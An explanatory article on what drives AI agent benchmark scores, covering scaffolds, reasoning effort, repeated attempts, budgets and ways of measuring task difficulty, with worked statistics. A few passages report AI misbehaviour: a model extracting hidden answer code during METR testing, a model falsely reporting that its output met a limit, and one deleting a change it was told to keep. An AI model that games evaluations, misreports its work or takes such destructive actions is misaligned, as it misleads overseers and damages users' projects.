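# Separating task difficulty, reasoning effort, repeated attempts and scaffolding in AI agent benchmarks

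## What goes into an AI agent's benchmark score?

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, running inside a program that lets it search files, execute code or make moves in a game, and receive the results. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers use the scores to compare models, customers use them to choose products, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge which abilities a model has. An agent's score depends on the model, but also on how hard the tasks are, how much reasoning the model may produce, how much text the agent may process, how many tries it gets and which program surrounds the model. Headlines usually mention only the model. Evaluators separate these influences with experiments that change one condition and hold the rest fixed, and with statistical models that estimate several effects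 at once.

The surrounding program alone can move a score by tens of points. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the top entry in ARC Prize's *Results*, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Fable's 81.2% is comparable to Astra's 70.3% but not to its 100%, which reflects a different setup as well as a different model. Fable 5.2 also has an entry of 97.72% in the results table. This is very probably an adapted-setup score, because the entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the same column are.

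ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore, infer the goal and plan, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on which levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs on each, compared with a human baseline. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

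In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work.

### One coding task, from prompt to score

Most agent benchmarks use tasks that are more ordinary than puzzle games, and a coding task shows the parts of a run more clearly. Suppose a date-handling library rejects 29 February in leap years, and the agent has to fix it. The task consists of a short description of the fault, a folder with the library's code, and a set of tests that the agent never sees.

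The model, meaning the trained language model by itself, can only take in and output text. To open a folder, it needs a scaffold, the program that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Many sources call this program a harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests, and how its context, the text it receives in a given call, is handled. An agent is a model running in a particular scaffold.

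The scaffold's first prompt contains a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model outputs some reasoning and then a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests an action. Here, it requests a search of the folder for the word "leap". The scaffold carries out the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Through further tool calls, the model opens a file, makes an edit, runs the library's own tests, gets an error message and makes a second edit. The full record of outputs, tool calls and results is called the trajectory.

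Evaluators fix several settings before this loop starts. Reasoning effort, set to a level such as low, high or max, controls how much the model reasons at each call. A token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the agent may read and write in the run. A simple scaffold sends the whole record back to the model at every call, so late calls use far more of the budget than early ones. A step limit caps the number of calls or actions. Some evaluators also cap spending. ARC Prize's testing policy allows $10,000 per run, although its published runs of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

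The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. An automatic grader then runs hidden tests on the code and records a pass only if every test succeeds. An agent gets zero if it fixes leap-year handling but breaks another date format, runs out of tokens one edit before finishing, or never finds the faulty file. A reader would need the trajectory to distinguish these failures, since they all receive the same score.

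An attempt is one independent run from a fresh start. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second attempt at the same task can turn out differently. If the agent repairs the library in three attempts out of five, the best estimate of its chance on a single attempt is 60%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is higher. ARC Prize publishes only one run for each setting, so the size of this random variation is unknown.

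For a benchmark of N tasks, the expected score is the average chance of success over the tasks:

score(m, s, e, b) = (1/N) × [p₁(m, s, e, b) + p₂(m, s, e, b) + … + p_N(m, s, e, b)]

Here m is the model, s the scaffold, e the reasoning effort, b the budget, and pᵢ the chance that one attempt at task i succeeds under those conditions. If a benchmark gives partial credit, as ARC-AGI-3 does, pᵢ is the expected credit on task i. Task difficulty affects the score through each pᵢ, which statistical models usually place on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A published percentage is the value of this function for one choice of m, s, e and b.

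The effects of these choices may not simply add together. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with a crossed design, which tries the same model in several combinations of scaffold and setting. The table below shows the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the difference calculated in the last column.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
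|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the setup added 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort level. The effect of effort also depended on the setup. Going from none to max added 27.5 points in the standard setup and 1.9 in the adapted one, where the score was already close to its ceiling. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The headline comparison for this model, 62.7% against 99.9%, mixes changes in setup and effort, because the first figure comes from max effort and the second from high. The score at low effort was well below the score with no reasoning at all, but with only one run for each combination of setup and effort, it is impossible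 to tell whether that difference is real or due to chance.

Across all effort levels, the adapted runs also used 49% fewer tokens than the standard runs on games the model solved in both setups. A fixed token budget would therefore have constrained the standard setup more, so the scaffold would have changed the score in this way too.

### Three things a score may be meant to measure

A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how the deployed agent performs with the model, scaffold and settings the vendor ships. The scaffold is therefore part of what the company wants to measure. If the vendor rewrites the scaffold without changing the model and the score rises from 60% to 70%, the product is ten points better, and the customer has no reason to correct for the change.

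Someone else may want to know how a model performs across ordinary scaffolds, perhaps because thousands of developers will build their own products on it. For that purpose, the same ten points are noise, because they mostly reflect one vendor's engineering and are a poor guide to the results another developer will get. The natural measure is the model's average score across many scaffolds, weighted by how common each one is.

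ARC Prize uses a standard setup because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system, The Decoder reported. One reason was a test with Duke University, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a scaffold hand-crafted for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the 97.1% evidently came from the work of the people who wrote the scaffold.

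Using the same minimal scaffold for every model removes that problem but introduces another, since a common interface may not suit all models equally. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7 points lower in the standard setup than in the adapted one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.7 points lower, according to Faisal's figures, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 16.5 points lower, if its 97.72% is indeed an adapted score. The standard setup is only one of the scaffolds a model might be used with. ARC Prize, which now publishes both kinds of result, defends the standard setup on the ground that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under such conditions. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but told The Decoder that they are acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

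A third purpose is to find the highest score a model can reach with any scaffold, effort level and budget that someone could realistically use. Every real test gives a lower bound on that score, and a better scaffold raises the bound. Zeng and colleagues took this approach with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as an executable program, check the program against what happens, and plan inside it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached about 99% on the benchmark's public games without any change to the models' weights. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The 99% therefore reflects the combined effect of a scaffold, a second attempt and a second model. This is a legitimate way to find out how far current models can go, but the result would be misleading as a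 description of either model in everyday use.

Which model ranks higher can depend on what the score is used for. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the other, while Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and, on the likely reading, 97.7%. Astra has the higher best score, but Fable is ahead by about eleven points for a customer whose own software resembles the standard setup. If both setups are equally likely, Fable also has the higher average, at 89.5% against Astra's 85.2%. The equal weights are arbitrary, though no choice of weights would be neutral, and two setups are a small sample.

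### Elicitation and underlying capability

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes writing better prompts, supplying suitable tools, raising the reasoning effort, enlarging the budget and allowing more attempts. A model's underlying capability is what it could do under good conditions, as distinct from what one test setup recorded. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from scores. Successes are stronger evidence than failures, because a genuine success shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup, whereas a failure may come from the model, the scaffold, the settings or bad luck.

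A benchmark setup can hide much of what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved all six levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game. OpenAI used its own scaffold, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of that game beyond the first, so a reader of the leaderboard could reasonably have concluded that the game was too hard for Sol.

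Sol scored 38.3% overall in OpenAI's scaffold, which The Decoder compared with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score is almost certainly for the public games, because Sol had scored 13.33% on those and OpenAI's title describes the gain as a tripling. If so, the two scores in The Decoder's comparison come from different setups and different sets of games. Sol's official score of 7.78% comes from games that ARC Prize keeps private, so the nearly fivefold gain from 7.78% to 38.3% would also reflect a change of games. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in the same month that ARC Prize recorded the official 7.78%.

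A weak test setup can lead a customer to buy the wrong product, and it can also lead a safety evaluator to miss a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons. Safety evaluators test a model so that its developer, or a government, can decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. If the scaffold discards the model's reasoning after every step, or the budget runs out halfway through an intrusion, the model may score low and be released with light safeguards. Outsiders will then run it in their own scaffolds, some of them better than the evaluator's, and these may bring out the ability that the test missed. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Safety evaluators therefore usually aim at the third purpose, measuring the best a model can be made to do, and treat elicitation as part of the test.

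Strong elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. The hand-crafted scaffold for Opus 4.6 contained much of the solution, and an evaluator who relied on its 97.1% score would have credited the model with a skill it did not show in the next game. ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own most generous test of GPT-6 Astra, which used a scaffold called PRO-LONG that let the model run code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games, and ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That combination may be the right thing for a safety evaluator to measure, provided that a real attacker could assemble it too. Evaluators who test under "good conditions" therefore need to specify the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and the amount of help from a human expert. An evaluator concerned about a lone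 amateur will specify these differently from one concerned about a state's intelligence service, and the two may reach different estimates for the same model.

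## How is the difficulty of a task measured?

A model with the same scaffold and budget scores lower on harder tasks, but difficulty has no natural unit. Evaluators instead use four proxies: the time a skilled person needs, expert ratings, the share of past agents that succeeded, and a number fitted by item response theory, a set of statistical methods best known for scoring exams.

The time a person needs to complete a task is easy to understand as a measure of difficulty and does not depend on the AI models under test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's recorded length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very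 slow attempt than the ordinary mean. The method becomes expensive for long tasks. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Expert ratings take less work to collect because nobody has to do the task. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need to fix each one: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. These bands are coarse, and only three tasks fall in the top one.

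Measuring a task's difficulty by the share of past agents that solved it requires no new runs once results exist, but it cannot distinguish between tasks that every agent solved, or between tasks that every agent failed. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested on SWE-bench Verified solved 230 of the 500 tasks, and all eight failed another 100. The share also depends on which agents were tested. A task may have a success rate of 73% because it is easy, or because only strong agents tried it.

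### Log-odds and the Rasch model

Item response theory corrects for the strength of the agents by estimating their abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It uses the log-odds scale, which converts a chance of success p to the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0, a 73% chance to 1 and a 27% chance to −1. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding effects on this scale never produces a chance above 100% or below 0%.

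The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It assumes that the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Taking exponentials of both sides gives p / (1 − p) = exp(ability − difficulty). Solving for p gives:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent with ability 1 therefore has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0, 27% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 3. The table below compares it with an agent of ability 2.

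| Difficulty | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 15 |

One extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task. In percentage points, the chance of success rises most when it is near 50%, and very little on tasks the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

To fit the model, analysts find the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. Suppose an agent of ability 1 solves one task 73% of the time, and an agent of ability 3 solves another task equally often. The model gives the first task a difficulty of 0 and the second a difficulty of 2. This adjustment for ability works only if shared tasks link the two agents, directly or through other agents, because otherwise their relative abilities cannot be determined. If every agent has failed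 a task, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite, so analysts usually add a further assumption, a statistical prior that pulls extreme values towards the middle.

A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies ability and so determines how sharply the chance of success rises as agents get stronger.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses the same S-shaped curve but puts human time in the place of fitted difficulty. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes people time t:

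P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t) to the power β. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task (odds of 1 to 4). Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. With β = 0.5, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still two hours.

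A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR first chooses a scaffold for the model using a small set of development tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits the curve to the passes and failures.

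*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's latest time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had reached about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR added because its earlier suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. For example, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon therefore mainly measures software work that a program can grade.

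Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version of the suite, and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on that suite, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public.

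Errors in the human times may also bias the results. METR calculated that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. A small change would be expected if most errors affect all models similarly, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

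The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are far above this flat stretch, so it matters more for the history of the trend than for their current horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) relies on the straight line to estimate human times from fitted difficulties for tasks that nobody has timed. Its estimates would be poor in the flat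 stretch, where tasks of nearly equal difficulty can differ fifteenfold in human time.

### Why long tasks may be harder

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each unit of a task. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and a single failure makes the whole task fail, the chance of completing n steps is q to the power n. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The chance falls to 50% at about 69 steps. Raising reliability to 99.5% doubles this to about 138 steps, so a small improvement per step can greatly increase the time horizon.

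If a model's failure rate is constant over the time a task takes a human, its chance of success on a task of length t is 2 to the power −t/h, where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, these would be 8.7 hours and 23 minutes.

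An agent that can repair its mistakes is much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose an agent still makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine mistakes out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then end in a fatal error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the chance is 61%. But repairs take extra steps and tokens, so a tight budget would reduce the gain.

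Agents that operate a computer seem to do little to repair their own errors. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair them. The benchmark has 108 workflows across email, banking, office programs and professional software, and the median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim from untidy receipts while a new email changes what it has to do. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, completed 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit. On the longest workflows, full completion fell towards zero while partial credit stayed high. This fits Ord's explanation, since an agent can do most of a long task correctly and still fail because of one uncorrected mistake. Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 72.6% for that model and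 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these scores include partial credit, they should be compared with the 54.8%.

But a single constant failure rate is too simple, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failure rate were the same for every task, more than nine in ten would have given mixed results over six or more runs.

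A Weibull curve relaxes the assumption of a constant failure rate by allowing the rate to rise or fall during a task, and includes the constant rate as a special case. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual curve, and the S-shaped curve with a single slope for all models did best. Even a good fit to average success rates is weak evidence about why models fail, because different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce similar averages.

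### Where the measures disagree

GPT-5's results also show that the time a task takes people leaves much of its difficulty for models unexplained. Some work that is slow for people is easy for models, such as writing a long program in a familiar style, while some work that people do almost without thinking is hard for models. On OSWorld 2.0, 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents, but so are 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Human difficulty is therefore informative on average, but a designer who assumed that tasks easy for people are also easy for agents would be wrong about at least 44% of them.

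Expert ratings are also a weak guide to how much work an agent will do. Bai and colleagues ran every SWE-bench Verified task four times with each of eight models, using the same scaffold, and compared the ratings with the tokens used. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Among tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11.1% of tasks rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

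Token use is an imperfect measure of difficulty, partly because it varies between models. Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the tasks they all solved. A task may also take many tokens without being hard, for example when an agent solves it reliably but reads many files to do so. The weak correlation between experts' estimates and token use shows that the estimates are a poor basis for setting a token budget, but it is less informative about how well they predict success.

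### Predicting difficulty before any agent runs

Benchmark designers want to estimate a new task's difficulty without paying for many runs. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results from 17 agent benchmarks, covering 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, and fitted a Rasch difficulty to each task. They tried to predict these difficulties from descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions. As part of this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reasoning about each task, and smaller models processed that text. The more uncertain the smaller models' next-token predictions were, the harder the task might be.

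The best combination of features reached a rank correlation of 0.399 with fitted difficulty when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.225 on a benchmark not included in its training data. The length of the task description alone gave correlations of only 0.086 and 0.101, respectively. The researchers estimate that the method needs about 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times. It could help a designer sort candidate tasks for an existing benchmark, but its predictions are too weak to replace running the tasks.

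Some measures of accuracy make predictions of task difficulty look better than they are. In *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty on coding benchmarks and evaluated the predictions with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A useless predictor would normally score 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and still obtained 0.715, because the agents' abilities alone predict many outcomes. An AUC of this size is therefore not evidence that a method can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

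### The circularity of fitted difficulty

Even a perfect predictor of fitted difficulty would reproduce the effects of the conditions under which past agents were run. Suppose a task requires 300,000 tokens and every past agent had a limit of 200,000. They all failed because of the limit, but the fit gives the task a very high difficulty. If a new agent with a limit of 500,000 solves the task, the fit then gives that agent an exceptionally high ability. A scaffold can distort the estimates in the same way, as it would have for the ARC-AGI-3 game that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in OpenAI's own setup.

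Krsteski and Meyer likewise note that fitted difficulty in their own estimates may reflect a strict grader, a task that is impossible as written, or a task that the models already know from training. Fitted ability may reflect the scaffold and its tools. They suggest examining tasks whose fitted difficulty is far from the prediction, because an unexpectedly hard task may have a broken grader and an unexpectedly easy one may have leaked into the training data.

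Human times remove the circularity from the difficulty estimate, because they do not come from agents' runs. An agent's estimated ability still depends on its scaffold, budget and grader, and only runs of the same model in several scaffolds can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Grading alone can change the estimate greatly. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs, even though the human times stayed the same.

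### Is progress even along the difficulty scale?

A single ability score summarizes progress adequately only if better models improve at every level of difficulty as the score predicts. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with METR's data on models released up to November 2025, comparing models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The table shows how fast success rates rose in each band of human time, in percentage points per year. The last column shows the rise that a Rasch model predicts if only overall ability changes.

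| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Success rates at first rose fastest on tasks of a few minutes, and later on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The Rasch model predicts most of this shift from rising ability alone, without assuming that newer models have a special strength on harder work. As models improve, success rates on easy tasks level off near 100%, while harder tasks reach the steep middle of the curve, where the same gain in ability raises success rates most. Only on tasks over four hours did success rates rise clearly faster than predicted, at 21 points a year against 12.9.

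This remainder could come from the models or from their scaffolds. Newer models nearly always run in newer scaffolds, so Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer directly, without a scaffold. From the results of 66 models on 1,055 problems, they estimated each model's ability using only the easy and medium problems. Later models did better on hard problems than that ability predicted, by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which raises the success rate on those problems from roughly 18% to 25%.

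The extra gain is fairly well supported for these models but may not apply to others. Its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.60 when the analysis allows for chance differences between models, but includes zero when it allows for differences between the 11 model families. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15. The result also depends on the assumption that hard problems separate strong models from weak ones as sharply as the other problems do. The gain would disappear if hard problems did so about a fifth more sharply, although the data suggest they do so less sharply.

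LiveCodeBench problems require relatively short reasoning, so the result does not explain the faster rise on METR's tasks of more than four hours. On those tasks, only one of the later models ran in a scaffold that earlier models had also used, and it was not a reasoning model. METR's data therefore cannot show how much of the extra progress on the longest tasks came from better models rather than better scaffolds.

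## Does more reasoning effort raise success, and on which tasks?

An evaluator can change reasoning effort while keeping the model, tasks and scaffold the same. This makes the effect of effort easier to isolate than that of a new model, which usually comes with a new scaffold. More effort usually raises average scores, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to tens of points, and part of it can come from luck or copied answers.

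### What an effort setting changes

Developers train their models to respond to the setting. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes how it did this for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which accepts effort levels from 1 to 100. During training, the model received the requested level in its instructions and lost some reward for every token of reasoning. The deduction was:

deduction = min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L), where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b₀) / τ)

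Here b is the effort level, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the maximum deduction. The deduction rate for reasoning is k₀ at b₀, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ determines how fast the rate falls as effort rises.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and another 10,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of success from 60% to 63%, adding 0.03 to the expected reward. If the penalty for those tokens is 0.10 at effort 25 and τ is 25, it falls to 0.037 at effort 50, 0.014 at 75 and 0.005 at 100. The penalty exceeds the gain at the two lower levels, so a model trained this way learns to stop there and to continue at the two higher ones. DeepSeek compared responses only with others at the same level, so training never directly rewarded the high setting for solving everything that the low setting solves.

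*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that other developers control reasoning effort in other ways. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lost reward in training when it exceeded a token budget for each problem, while Alibaba's Qwen3 has its reasoning cut off at a limit. The names of the levels are also arbitrary. For example, DeepSeek's "low" is 50 on its scale of 100. Two models set to "high" may therefore work under very different conditions, so comparisons between levels are most meaningful within one model.

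In an agent, the effort setting also changes how many calls the model makes. GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh on the SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks it solved at every effort level. Its mean cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Nearly half of the increase came from text the model read rather than wrote, because each call processes the growing record again.

Many of the extra steps are checks. Sun and colleagues used a language model to label the steps in a sample of runs. From Claude Sonnet 5's lowest effort level to its highest, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. More checking does not always improve the result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader rejected it, while the low-effort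 run passed. In another, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a change that the task required it to keep.

### Eight models at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, varying the reasoning effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed for each model. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), require one model call per question. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and a sample of SWE-Bench Pro (44 coding tasks), use agents. To limit the cost, the researchers ran each agent task once at each effort level. The table shows the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved. "Top" is xhigh for the first four models and max for the others, and a dash marks a level they did not test.

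| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | – | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% |
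| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | 69.7% |

Six of the seven models with a low setting scored higher at their top effort level than at low, and the seven gained about ten points on average. Each score has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points either way, so most of the differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. Kimi K3's lower score at max could also be due to the time limit on each task, because a model that reasons for longer is more likely to reach it.

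Turning reasoning off did not always lower success below the low-effort level. Three of the six models tested at both settings solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off than at low effort, as GPT-6 Astra had done on ARC-AGI-3. But on AIME, Inkling scored 77.7% at low effort and only 25.7% with reasoning off. This is likely because an agent can make up for missing reasoning by taking more steps, which is impossible when it has only one call. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Kimi K3, which wrote about 12 times as much text in responses and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort on two of the paper's four benchmarks.

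### Does higher effort lose tasks that lower effort solves?

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high, and failed eight it had solved. Sun and colleagues call such losses regressions and argue that average scores hide them. But with one run per task at each level, luck would produce both losses and gains even if the extra effort made no difference.

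If Sol had an 84% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at each effort level, it would have about a 13% chance (0.84 × 0.16) of solving a given task at high and failing it at xhigh. On average, it would lose about 12 tasks and gain about 12 others. It actually lost eight and gained five.

This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because real tasks differ and an agent cannot lose a task that it always solves. But much less randomness could still produce as many reversals as Sol had. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks on every run, and the outcomes of the other 63 were fixed, there would be 13 reversals on average. The imbalance between losses and gains is also unremarkable. If each reversal is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, 13 reversals split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

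The researchers acknowledged the problem and checked their finding on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original software tasks with published results for four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the four runs passed, and a solved task as lost only if all four runs at the next level up failed. Every model still lost at least one task with each step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh.

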